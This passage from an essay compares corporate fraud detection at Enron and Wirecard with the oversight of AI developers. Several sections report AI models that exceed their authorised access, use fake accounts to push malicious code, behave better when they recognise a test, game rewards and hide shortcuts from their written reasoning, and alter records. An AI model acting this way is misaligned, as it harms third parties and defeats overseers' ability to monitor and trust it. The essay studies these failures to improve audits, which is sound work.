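| Meta entered a specially tuned Llama 4 Maverick in a public ranking | Possibly deception, about performance | Strong on the facts, weak on the intent |

The Llama case comes closest to deception, but it concerned how well a chatbot performed rather than whether it was dangerous.

### Eighty-one days

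On 18 July 2026 Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic had told the model to invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reported that the company notified the police on 7 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable", according to The Business Times.

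Most of the delay seems to have occurred because Anthropic failed to find the tip sooner. *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) relays a TechCrunch report that Anthropic took more than two months to find it. At most 19 days of the 81-day delay therefore fell between finding the tip and telling the police. Nineteen days is still slow for reporting a false tip about a murder, but Anthropic was also investigating other cases, some involving government agencies, and it published a report on them two days after it called the police.

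There is no sign that Anthropic tried to hide the tip. The police website had marked it as spam and never forwarded it, and the police didn't know about it until the company told them. Anthropic could have concealed the incident by doing nothing.

### Models that nobody outside has seen

In November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones. According to Axios, these models had proved hard to contain or control in internal tests, and many employees no longer believed their company could release the strongest ones safely.

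Every developer has an unreleased model in preparation, so having one is not concealment. Anthropic had itself mentioned an internal research model when it disclosed some incidents in July. The claim about control is more serious, because it would be selective disclosure if the tests went badly while the companies gave the public a milder picture. Outsiders can't tell whether that happened without seeing the results. Axios depended on insiders, who may fear for their jobs if they speak openly. The companies' replies sound more like confirmation than denial. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

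Secrecy could also hide a model's weakness. Enron's managers never gained from rumours that Enron was dangerous, but an AI developer might gain from such rumours, because a dangerous model is presumably a powerful one. In *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, Olson (2026) noted that Anthropic was expected to seek $100 billion from investors while its leaders warned that AI might destroy humanity, and Olson thinks this combination confuses people. An outside evaluator should therefore be ready to find that a secret model is less capable than its reputation suggests.

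### What the developers volunteered

The best evidence of good faith is that developers have disclosed embarrassing incidents that outsiders might never have found. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that on 30 July 2026 Anthropic said some of its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the tests connected to the internet. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package. SecurityWeek reported that fifteen third parties installed it and that the model used it to enter a security company's systems. Anthropic says it notified everyone affected, and it commissioned METR to investigate, with wide access to transcripts and staff.

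OpenAI disclosed six reports of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour by its models in September. Evaluators have had to report incidents in their own work too. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems on 28 July and published its account a week later, according to its *Incident Report*. AI agents under test had acted against real people and organisations. They included agents running on OpenAI and Anthropic models, according to Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*.

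Enron and Wirecard volunteered nothing comparable before outsiders forced them to respond. The difference is real but smaller than it may seem, because these disclosures are about what models did, while Wirecard hid what its managers did. A company will find it much easier to report a misbehaving model than a dishonest chief executive.

A developer also can't disclose what it hasn't found. Anthropic's first search, of more than 141,000 records from cybersecurity testing, missed an incident that the company found only when it widened the search. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* gives the size of the wider search in its title. In August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* described another search, for models that had escaped their test environments. It covered recent tests of unreleased models. Haiku 4.5 was already on sale,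 so a search like this would not have found the Philadelphia tip, even though the model had submitted it six weeks earlier.

We could estimate how much a developer discloses by comparing its reports with incidents that outsiders find for themselves. Suppose outsiders find ten incidents and the developer had already reported six of them:

6 ÷ 10 = 60 per cent

If the outsiders were equally likely to find reported and unreported incidents, the developer is probably reporting about 60 per cent of all incidents of that kind. Biologists estimate the size of animal populations in a similar way. Outsiders have independently found too few AI incidents for this estimate to be useful, and the Philadelphia police did not recognise the one in their own records.

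### When the model recognises the test

An AI model may behave differently when an auditor examines it. Wirecard's managers could forge a letter from a bank, but the balance in the account stayed the same whether or not an auditor looked at it. Volkswagen's engineers had to program their cars to behave differently in emissions tests, but AI models can get better at recognising tests as they become more capable, without anybody intending it.

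OpenAI says its newer models can often tell when somebody is testing them, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports figures that Anthropic published for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviewed transcripts of automated audits, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant the model had internally treated the situation as a test and this had shaped a substantive choice. The share scoring 6 or more was 43 per cent, compared with between 32 and 36 per cent for three earlier models.

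The essay's main complaint is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the model's awareness of being tested changed its behaviour. The complaint is fair, because without that estimate nobody can tell whether a better test result means a better model. Suppose two models each misbehave in 10 per cent of the situations they treat as real and 1 per cent of those they treat as tests. If the older model recognises half of its tests and the newer one recognises 90 per cent, the rate of misbehaviour in tests falls from 5.5 per cent to 1.9 per cent, even though the newer model behaves no better in situations it treats as real.

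Older model: (0.5 × 1) + (0.5 × 10) = 5.5 per cent

Newer model: (0.9 × 1) + (0.1 × 10) = 1.9 per cent

Measured misbehaviour falls by about two-thirds, although both models behave equally badly with real users.

AISI met this problem when it investigated its own incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the intended limits in nine of 43 test runs. In the most severe case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) says no harm resulted. When AISI replayed the scenario in a simulation, newer Claude models attacked less often but also stated more often that they were in a test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether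 better training or evaluation awareness explains the improvement. Both explanations predict the same test results, so more tests of the same kind won't settle the disagreement.

Evaluators can't rely on a model's own account of what it believed either. In the replays, Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was attacking were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found similar results in models from other developers. They advise evaluators to count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This seems right, since otherwise a model could excuse any result by mentioning one. Anthropic found much the same when it edited a transcript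 from one of its own incidents to make it clearer that the situation was real. Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of harm and still attacked.

None of this proves that models set out to deceive the people who examine them. The fake accounts were deceptive, but they targeted the maintainer, not AISI. Anthropic says that Claude never tried to conceal evidence of its actions in the company's own four incidents. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) looked for models that sabotage research and confirmed no case in the four frontier models it examined. But in case studies Anthropic published in July 2026, agents altered records, hid a change to code or mislabelled a transcript. So models can do such things, but there is little evidence that they often do. The reassuring results also come mostly from tests, and an untrustworthy model could have produced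 them if it recognised that it was being tested.

### From 11.2 to 36.4 per cent

Developers can also accidentally teach a model to leave things out of its chain of thought, the written reasoning that people and other AI systems read to check for misbehaviour. In October 2026 Google described a case in which a penalty for reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing the task as intended, accidentally applied to this reasoning as well.

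Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The model took 11.2 per cent of its shortcuts without mentioning them at the start of the training run, and 36.4 per cent by the end. Terms related to shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in its reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26 per cent more frequent.

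If those signs track the number of shortcuts, then every 100 at the start had become 126 by the end:

Unmentioned: 100 × 0.112 = 11, rising to 126 × 0.364 = 46

Mentioned: 100 − 11 = 89, falling to 126 − 46 = 80

Counting only the shortcuts that the model mentioned would have shown a fall of about 10 per cent, when the true number rose by 26 per cent. Searching for the tell-tale terms would have suggested an even larger fall.

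This was one small run, and Google says it was not part of any production model. But Google compared it with a similar run in which the reasoning was no longer visible to the penalty, and there the mentions stayed roughly constant. That is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions. The penalty applied to certain words, and the model could avoid it by leaving them out while still using the shortcut. This could happen without the model wanting to hide anything.

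In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Google also reports that Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it to do so, though in rare cases during training the model tried to game its grading.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes from pre-release tests that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening.

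### An honest company with a false picture

A developer deceived by its own model can unknowingly publish a false safety report. Wirecard's supervisory board was in a similar position, because it relied on managers' reports and could have repeated them to shareholders in good faith. In its first report on sabotage risk, Anthropic (2025) asked whether deception by its models could have distorted its understanding of them.

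Comparing a company's private and public claims, the usual check for fraud, doesn't help when a model has misled the company, because the two will agree and both will be wrong. METR could compare Anthropic's private estimate of its research speed with the published one because the company knew what it believed.

Trying to correct the problem may also make it harder to see. When Google penalised the visible signs of shortcuts in a training run, fewer signs remained but the shortcuts increased, whereas fixing an accounting error makes the accounts more accurate. A developer that kept training until its monitors stopped detecting shortcuts might sincerely report success even if the shortcuts continued.

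The best protection is evidence that doesn't depend on what the model writes. AISI discovered its incident because security staff saw data leaving the network. If they had relied on Mythos 5's reasoning, they might have read its claim that the people it was attacking did not exist.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which show how much an auditor has checked and how much it has taken on trust. The cost figures are their own rough estimates.

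| Level | Length and cost | What the auditor examines | What the auditor takes on trust | Ready, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | One AI system, with a few internal documents | Most of what the company says | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Samples of logs, decision records and training data, with interviews across the company | That the samples are representative and nobody is actively deceiving the auditor | Early to mid-2026 |
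| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Any model, system, process or decision | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Perhaps early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | The computing hardware too, with unannounced inspections | That nobody has found a wholly new way to cheat, or an unknown flaw in well-studied cryptography | Perhaps late 2027 |

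An AAL-1 auditor might conclude that three weeks of testing found no evidence of a certain hacking ability. The testing could miss intentional concealment, or an ability that takes sophisticated elicitation to bring out. EY's audits of Wirecard resembled this level when EY accepted documents and screenshots instead of asking the bank, but EY was supposed to give reasonable assurance. If the auditor states the level, readers know what the auditor has not checked.

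At AAL-2, the auditor repeats some of the company's tests and checks that the model it examined is the one customers use. This should catch sloppy work and a company that publishes only its favourable results. But it could miss a secret training run, or a problem in a system nobody sampled, perhaps a small model that fills in forms on random websites. Ruling out a powerful hidden model would require AAL-3.

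In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged AAL-3 at least very difficult to achieve and AAL-4 infeasible. One reason is that an auditor can't rule out a hidden model without accounting for how the company used its computing power, and nobody yet knew how to do this well. AAL-3 calls for logs with cryptographic proof of their origin. AAL-4 also calls for chips that can prove what they are running and records that reveal tampering, and it requires destroying sample chips to look for hidden changes. Secure systems that let an evaluator test a model without either side exposing its secrets had worked only on small models not in commercial use.

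The organisational obstacles were just as serious. AAL-3 needs several accredited auditors who stay for years, may examine anything, and are paid by someone other than the developer. No accreditation scheme existed for such auditors. AAL-4 would probably need governments as well, partly because some of the information is secret for national security reasons. Cost is a smaller problem. An audit costing $5 million a year would be 0.005 per cent of the $100 billion that Anthropic was expected to seek from investors.

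By these standards, METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic roughly resembled AAL-2 in length and use of interviews, though the review covered only one question. Transluce's six weeks at OpenAI are closer to AAL-1 in length. Neither arrangement gives the evaluator authority to examine whatever it likes, so neither approaches AAL-3.

The levels mainly measure how well an audit would withstand a dishonest company, and a misleading model is partly a separate problem. Auditors start looking for deliberate underperformance by models at AAL-2 and study models' internal workings in depth at AAL-3. Brundage and colleagues say that even then, the best methods of aligning models may still have unknown weaknesses. AAL-4 mainly adds proof of what the company ran and on which chips. Even with a perfect record of a test, an auditor would still have to work out whether the model had recognised that it was being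 tested.

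## Who exposed the frauds, and who could do the same for AI?

People with no official duty to check Enron or Wirecard did much to expose them. They included short sellers, who had bet against the shares, as well as journalists and employees. AI companies also have journalists covering them and worried employees, but almost no short sellers, and employees who talk to outsiders take a considerable risk.

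### Doubts about Enron

Jim Chanos, a hedge fund manager, began studying Enron's public filings in October 2000. According to *Enron*, an article on how the press covered the company, he found murky references to deals involving its senior officers and saw insiders selling a lot of shares. He bet against Enron in November, and in February 2001 he tipped off Bethany McLean, a reporter at *Fortune*. He made a large profit when the shares fell. He had a financial reason to read footnotes that most investors skipped, but Enron's admirers could distrust him for the same reason.

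*Is Enron overpriced?* (McLean, 2001) asked how the company made its money and found that even analysts could not explain it. The article did not allege fraud, but *The Enron Story That Waited To Be Told* (Kurtz, 2002) reported that Enron's executives still tried hard to discourage McLean. Jeffrey Skilling called her unethical and hung up, and chairman Kenneth Lay complained to her managing editor. Andrew Fastow flew to New York to assure *Fortune* that Enron was in great shape, but the magazine published the article anyway.

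Sherron Watkins, an Enron vice president and former Andersen auditor, knew much more. In June 2001 she began reviewing assets that Enron might sell. Entities called the Raptors were supposed to cover losses on some of these assets, but they had little to pay with except Enron shares. She testified under oath to the U.S. House of Representatives that the Raptors owed Enron more than $700 million and that Enron's shareholders would bear the loss.

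Watkins thought she would lose her job if she confronted Skilling or Fastow. When Skilling resigned in August, she wrote anonymously to Lay and then met him for about half an hour. He promised to look into her concerns. A colleague told her that when Fastow learned who had written the letter, he wanted to fire her and seize her computer. She kept her job, but she asked to stop working for Fastow and moved to human resources.

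Watkins, who became famous as the Enron whistleblower, had warned only people inside the company and a former mentor at Andersen. The public learned of her memos in January 2002, six weeks after the bankruptcy. Her testimony shows that a fraud need not be secret inside a company. She said it was "common knowledge" that the Raptors depended on Enron shares, and that most colleagues assumed some accounting rule allowed it.

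### Seventy gigabytes

A hedge fund manager, John Hempton, also started the press investigation of Wirecard. In the summer of 2014, he suggested that Dan McCrum of the *Financial Times* look into the company. McCrum noticed that Wirecard kept buying obscure Asian firms, and on a trip to Bahrain he found that a supposed client was bogus. He began publishing his doubts in 2015, but he had no internal documents.

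Pav Gill supplied the leaked emails that helped expose Wirecard. He joined the company in Singapore in September 2017 as its head of legal affairs for Asia and the Pacific. After colleagues told him about suspected forgery in the finance department, he helped start an internal inquiry, but senior managers kept it from getting far and he left under pressure in 2018. Dan McCrum of the *Financial Times* then received 70 gigabytes of emails and spent months checking them. The newspaper began publishing the results in January 2019, and BaFin, the German financial regulator, responded by pursuing the journalists and short sellers.

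Short sellers had been making similar accusations for years, at some cost. Wirecard's shares traded at roughly 40 euros in the spring of 2015 and above 190 in September 2018. An investor who shorted the shares in 2015 would have been right about the company but down about 150 euros a share three years later.

KPMG's special investigation came last. Shortly before the report came out, Wirecard told investors that KPMG had found no evidence of false accounting. Unlike McCrum and Gill, KPMG could ask for proof of the bank balances and report that it had received none. But without Gill's emails and McCrum's articles, Wirecard would have had little reason to hire KPMG.

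### Who usually finds a fraud?

Enron and Wirecard were not unusual in this respect. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009; published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales examined alleged frauds between 1996 and 2004 at American companies with at least $750 million in assets. They started from class action lawsuits and removed those that courts had dismissed or that had settled for less than $3 million, which left 216 cases. For each case, they searched about 800 news articles to find out who first exposed the problem.

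In 152 cases, groups other than the company's own management or board discovered the fraud. The table lists the main ones, with their nearest counterparts in AI.

| Who exposed the fraud | Share of the 152 cases | Nearest counterpart in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 17% | Developers' staff |
| Short sellers | 14.5% | Almost none for privately held developers |
| Financial analysts | About 14% | Researchers who test released models |
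| Journalists | 13% | Journalists |
| Industry regulators | 13% | The EU's AI Office |
| Auditors | 10.5% | Evaluators such as METR |
| SEC | 7% | The SEC, for statements to investors |

Journalists mattered more in the biggest cases. Their share rose to 24 per cent when Dyck and colleagues gave more weight to frauds with larger fines and settlements. Dyck and colleagues credited Enron's exposure to the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal*, which had published Jonathan Weil's article, rather than to Watkins.

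These shares may understate what auditors do. An auditor who makes a client correct its accounts before publication prevents a scandal, so the case never enters the data. The auditors' share rose from 6 to 24 per cent after the Enron and WorldCom scandals, which suggests that they could find more fraud when they had stronger reasons to look.

People who exposed a fraud usually suffered for it. Of the employees whose names became public, 82 per cent said they had lost their job, left under pressure or had their duties changed significantly. Half of the auditors who exposed a fraud lost the client soon afterwards, compared with about 15 per cent of those who audited a fraudulent company but did not expose it. Journalists did better, since a big story often led to a better job.

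A more recent survey gives outside auditors an even smaller role. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, a professional body, collected 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories for ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026). External audits first detected at most 3 per cent of them, although 83 per cent of the organisations had their accounts audited. Tips detected 43 per cent, and employees supplied 55 per cent of the tips:

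0.43 × 0.55 = 24 per cent of all cases

This comparison is a little unfair to auditors. About 90 per cent of the cases involved theft or misuse of an organisation's assets, often in amounts too small to matter to an audit. Only about 6 per cent involved false financial statements, as the Enron and Wirecard frauds did.

None of these figures includes frauds that nobody found. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates the number of undetected frauds from what happened to Andersen's former clients. After Enron collapsed, journalists, investors and new auditors examined these companies much more closely. If the companies had been no more dishonest than others beforehand, any extra fraud that came to light must have existed before the closer scrutiny began.

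Suppose that people find fraud at 30 of 1,000 ordinary companies and at 90 of 1,000 former Andersen clients:

30 ÷ 90 = one-third

Ordinary scrutiny would then catch at most a third of frauds, because even the closer scrutiny may have missed some. This example is invented, but it matches the study's main result, which implies that about 10 per cent of large listed American companies were committing securities fraud in an average year. The estimate assumes that Andersen's clients were typical, which fits what Eisenberg and Macey found. It also counts allegations that companies settled without admitting anything as fraud.

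### Whom may an AI employee tell?

Employees are the most promising informants about AI, because only they see unreleased models and internal arguments every day. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects some of them. A frontier developer may not punish an employee for reporting a breach of the law, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. An employee who turns out to be wrong is still protected if they had reasonable grounds for believing what they reported.

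The protection also covers only staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, and only when they report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone in the company with authority over them or over the problem. It doesn't cover reports to journalists or to evaluators such as METR. Other employees can use California's general whistleblower law, but that mainly protects reports of lawbreaking, and much of what worries people about AI is legal.

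European rules are broader. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act. It also protects contractors and former employees, and it allows whistleblowers to go to the press in some circumstances, such as when the authorities have failed to act. But it probably offers little protection to someone who works for a developer in San Francisco.

In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a federal bill that would protect AI workers, including contractors, who report serious dangers, even when no law has been broken. It does not appear to have become law.

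Legal protection may not be enough to make people speak up. Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that the protection Congress gave employees after Enron changed how often they exposed frauds. Financial rewards seem to work better. American law lets people who expose fraud against the government keep 15 to 30 per cent of what it recovers. In health care, where companies do a lot of business with the government, employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds, compared with 14 per cent in other industries. SB 53 offers no such reward.

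AI employees may also have a lot to lose. Until May 2024, departing OpenAI staff could lose shares they had already earned if they criticised the company, under the terms of their exit agreements. OpenAI dropped these terms after they became public.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI's dismissal of Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni shows how hard it can be to tell whistleblowing from an ordinary breach of confidentiality. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the company had accused the three of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. News of the dismissals came on 1 October 2026, less than three weeks after Sam Altman had promised evaluators employee-like access.

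ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that an investigation found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". In the same article, Korbak said OpenAI had told him the reason was how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job.

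The other two gave different accounts, which appear in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), a commentary by people who help AI whistleblowers. Balesni said OpenAI had told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He had been working on an agreement between companies to keep AI reasoning readable, and said he removed sensitive details before sharing anything. Wang said she had accidentally opened an executive's email because of an IT error and had reported it within minutes.

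In the cases of Korbak and Balesni, both sides agree that the dispute concerned information and outsiders, but they disagree about what the rules allowed. OpenAI has published no evidence for its version. It may have good reasons to keep personnel matters private, but outsiders can't judge the dispute as a result. Someone trusted by both sides could compare what Korbak told METR with his written instructions.

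Unlike Gill, none of the three claims to have revealed a hidden danger. They say they were doing their jobs. SB 53 would probably not protect Korbak even if he had told METR about a catastrophic risk, because METR is neither a public authority nor part of OpenAI. This gap is odd when developers are inviting evaluators in. Extending the protection to conversations with evaluators the company has approved would close the gap without letting employees send secrets to anyone they liked.

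### What outsiders can find for themselves

Victims have already exposed some AI incidents. Koch points out that OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face only after Hugging Face had announced the breach. Outside investigators then found at least one other incident that OpenAI had kept quiet for weeks. Altman admitted that the company had not been as fast as it would have liked. These cases make developers' voluntary disclosures look less candid.

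More incidents emerged after the Hugging Face attack, including some involving an Australian Medicare site and American government websites. Something similar happened with Andersen's clients, when a scandal led people to look harder and find more. But no comparable group of developers escaped the extra attention, so nobody can calculate how many incidents usually go unnoticed.

Outside researchers are in much the same position as Chanos. They can study a released model through an ordinary user account, as he studied published financial statements, and give reasons to doubt a developer's claims. They can't examine an internal model that stays on the developer's own computers. Journalists can publish what researchers find, but they need sources to report on internal matters. Axios relied on insiders for its report on powerful unreleased models, and readers had no documents like Gill's emails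 to check it against.

### Betting against an AI developer

Short sellers can hardly bet against OpenAI or Anthropic while the companies are privately held. Private companies usually restrict who may own their shares, and there is no public market in which to borrow them. So an investor who discovers that a developer's safety claims are false has no easy way to profit from it.

Betting against a listed company that owns part of the developer is a poor substitute. If the stake makes up 5 per cent of the listed company's value, news that halves the developer's value should lower the listed company's shares by only about 2.5 per cent:

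0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025

Google's AI business has a similar problem, because Alphabet's share price also depends on advertising and much else.

Anthropic has been preparing to sell shares to the public. A listing would require it to publish audited accounts and tell investors about its main risks, and investors could sue over false statements. Its employees would gain federal protection for reporting securities fraud. Short sellers could also afford their own tests of its models if they expected to find something that would lower its share price.

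But short sellers would only look for problems that could lower a company's share price. False revenue lowers the price once people discover it, whereas a dangerous new AI ability might raise it if investors think the ability will sell. Harm to people who are neither customers nor shareholders might not affect the price unless the company has to pay for it. Short sellers can also profit from false alarms, so a supervisor would have to check their reports.

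### A lie or an opinion?

An insider is most useful when the company has said something the insider knows to be false. Gill's emails could show that documents were forged, and Watkins could point to a debt of more than $700 million, so neither had to persuade anyone of a theory about the future.

An employee of an AI company may have only an opinion to offer. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model will cause a disaster, while the company's published estimate is 1 per cent. The researcher could be right, but the company hasn't lied if its managers believe their figure. SB 53 reflects this difficulty. It bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk but exempts those that a developer makes reasonably and in good faith.

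The same person can provide both a fact that others can confirm and a personal judgement. In Anthropic's survey of 16 employees about Claude Opus 4.6, one employee never directly answered the follow-up question. That employee could have told a reporter that the company's published summary was inaccurate, and METR could have confirmed it. If the employee had also said that the model was dangerous, that would have been one person's judgement, and the reporter would have needed to ask what it was based on and what the other 15 thought.

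## Which reforms that followed the frauds would work for AI?

Employees, journalists and short sellers find frauds too irregularly to replace routine checks, so after Enron the US Congress tried to improve those checks. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of July 2002, which passed the Senate 99–0, changed what auditors could sell to their clients, how long they could stay with a client, what executives had to sign and who inspected auditors. After Wirecard, a 2021 German reform let BaFin examine companies' accounts without waiting for FREP, limited audit firms to ten years with the same listed client and made auditors liable for larger damages.

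The table shows which half of DeAngelo's formula each American reform mainly affects.

| Reform | What American law now requires | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on consulting | Auditors may not sell certain services to companies they audit | Reporting |
| Rotation | The partner in charge of an audit hands over after five years | Reporting, at some cost to discovery |
| Certification | The chief executive and finance chief sign the company's reports | Reporting, by the company itself |
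| Tests of internal controls | Managers check the company's financial procedures each year, and larger companies' auditors do too | Discovery |
| Inspector of auditors | A public board examines audit firms' work and can punish them | Both |

### Advice from the auditor

Andersen was Enron's outside auditor and also did some of its internal auditing. Sarbanes-Oxley bans that combination, and also bars outside auditors from doing a client's bookkeeping, designing its financial computer systems and providing several other services. An auditor that sells fewer other services to a client should be more willing to report what it finds.

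It is hard to show that the ban improved audits. William Kinney, Zoe-Vonna Palmrose and Susan Scholz (2004) used fees from before the ban to test whether companies that bought more services from their auditors restated their accounts more often. They found no significant link for internal auditing or system design, both of which Congress later banned, but they found one for a group of unspecified services. Companies that paid their auditors more for tax advice, which Congress still allows, restated less often. Perhaps tax work teaches auditors things about a company that help them find errors, in which case banning it too would have made errors harder to find.

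AI evaluators face the same trade-off. Goodfire may learn more about OpenAI's models by working on their training runs than it could from an outside test, but Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that an evaluator's objectivity is open to question if it helped design the controls under review. The point is sound, although Desai's firm sells AI assurance and might gain from stricter rules about who qualifies as an evaluator.

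Under a workable rule in financial auditing, auditors may tell a client that a control is weak but may not build its replacement. An AI evaluator could likewise tell OpenAI that its monitors miss a kind of misbehaviour and leave the repair to someone else. The rule would not reduce evaluators' dependence on developers for access.

### A new pair of eyes

If auditors come to approve bad accounts in small steps, as the theory of escalating commitment suggests, the main advantage of rotation is that a new auditor has no earlier opinions to defend. But a new auditor also knows less about the company.

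Some evidence suggests that changing the audit partner helps. Clive Lennox, Xi Wu and Tianyu Zhang (2014) studied partner rotation in China, using records of auditors' corrections to draft accounts. Auditors made corrections more often in a departing partner's last year and in the successor's first year. Departing partners may have made more corrections because they expected their successors to find whatever they had let through.

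Requiring companies to change their whole audit firm looks less useful. Italy has required this since 1975, and Mara Cameran and colleagues (2015) found that the quality of audited profits was lower in the first three years after a change, although the new firms worked more hours than usual. In Gujarat, factories had to change audit firms after three years, and their auditors still reported many false readings. The American audit regulator considered the same kind of rule in 2011 but dropped it after strong opposition from companies and Congress.

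Forcing AI developers to change evaluators would be expensive while so few organisations are qualified. Suppose an evaluator needs six months to learn a developer's systems:

Change every two years: 0.5 ÷ 2 = 25 per cent of the time spent learning

Change every ten years: 0.5 ÷ 10 = 5 per cent

The extra cost may be smaller in practice, because models change so quickly that an evaluator who stays has to keep relearning too. But a rotation rule would give a developer a respectable way to get rid of a troublesome evaluator. Changing only the person who leads the work would keep most of the knowledge, but the new leader would probably be less independent than one at a large audit firm, since evaluators are small organizations and the new leader may have worked on the old assessment.

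### What an executive can sign

Under Sarbanes-Oxley, a company's chief executive and chief financial officer must certify that, as far as they know, its reports contain no important false statements. Anyone who wilfully certifies a false report faces up to 20 years in prison. Congress wanted to stop executives from claiming they had left the accounts to others.

Executives can still sometimes avoid conviction by claiming they didn't know the accounts were false. Richard Scrushy, who ran the health care company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive tried under the US rule that chief executives must certify their company's accounts. Five of the company's former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty, but a jury acquitted Scrushy in 2005 because prosecutors had to prove what he himself knew. German executives were already signing a similar assurance when Wirecard published its false accounts.

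An AI developer's chief executive could sign its risk reports. This might deter plain lies, but it would do little about overconfidence, because an executive who believes a model is safe can sign honestly even if the tests were poor. The threat of prison could also make the reports vaguer.

It would be better to have executives certify things they can know. Sarbanes-Oxley already does this in part by requiring them to certify that they have told their auditor about every significant weakness in the company's controls. Executives at an AI company could certify that it has shown its evaluator every internal test or estimate that points to a higher risk than the published report does. Anthropic voluntarily shared this kind of information when it let METR read its private doubts about "a factor of 2". If executives had to sign such a certificate, withholding those doubts would make it false,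 whether or not the doubts were correct.

### Testing the alarms

Sarbanes-Oxley's most expensive requirement is the yearly check of internal controls, the procedures meant to keep a company's accounts accurate. A survey of 217 companies by Financial Executives International, an association of finance chiefs, found that the average first-year cost was $4.36 million. The SEC had predicted about $91,000, not counting auditors' fees.

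Auditors' tests of companies' internal controls seem to have had some value. Small companies are exempt from these tests. Weili Ge, Allison Koester and Sarah McVay (2017) estimated that the exemption saved them $388 million in audit fees over several years, but cost them $719 million in earnings because they failed to find and fix weaknesses in their controls. However, the tests miss a lot. Sarah Rice and David Weber (2012) studied companies that later had to restate their accounts because of weak controls, and found that only a minority had disclosed the weaknesses at the time.

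This reform would probably transfer best to AI, because whether a safeguard works is usually a question of fact. Such a check might have found the gap in Anthropic's classifiers well before eleven months had passed. Evaluators would learn more by testing the safeguards than by reading about them. For example, they could send forbidden requests through each of a developer's products without warning and count how many the classifiers stop. But a developer can run all its controls as designed and still underestimate a model that has learned to evade them.

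### Who inspects the auditors?

American audit firms used to review each other. Deloitte approved Andersen's system of quality control in a report released in January 2002, a month after Enron's bankruptcy. For auditors of listed companies, Sarbanes-Oxley replaced these reviews with inspections by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit supervised by the SEC. The PCAOB inspects the largest firms every year and can fine or ban auditors. Its inspectors choose some of a firm's audits, read the files and judge whether the auditor had enough evidence for its opinion.

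Auditors often gathered too little evidence. The share of inspected audits with this problem rose from 29 per cent in 2020 to 46 per cent in 2023, then fell to 39 per cent in 2024. At the four largest American firms, it fell from 26 per cent in 2023 to 20 per cent in 2024. The PCAOB saw further improvement across a broad range of firms in 2025 (Bramwell, 2026, *Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says*). In August, Cohn (2026) reported in *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements* that the latest reports on the six largest firms also showed better results.

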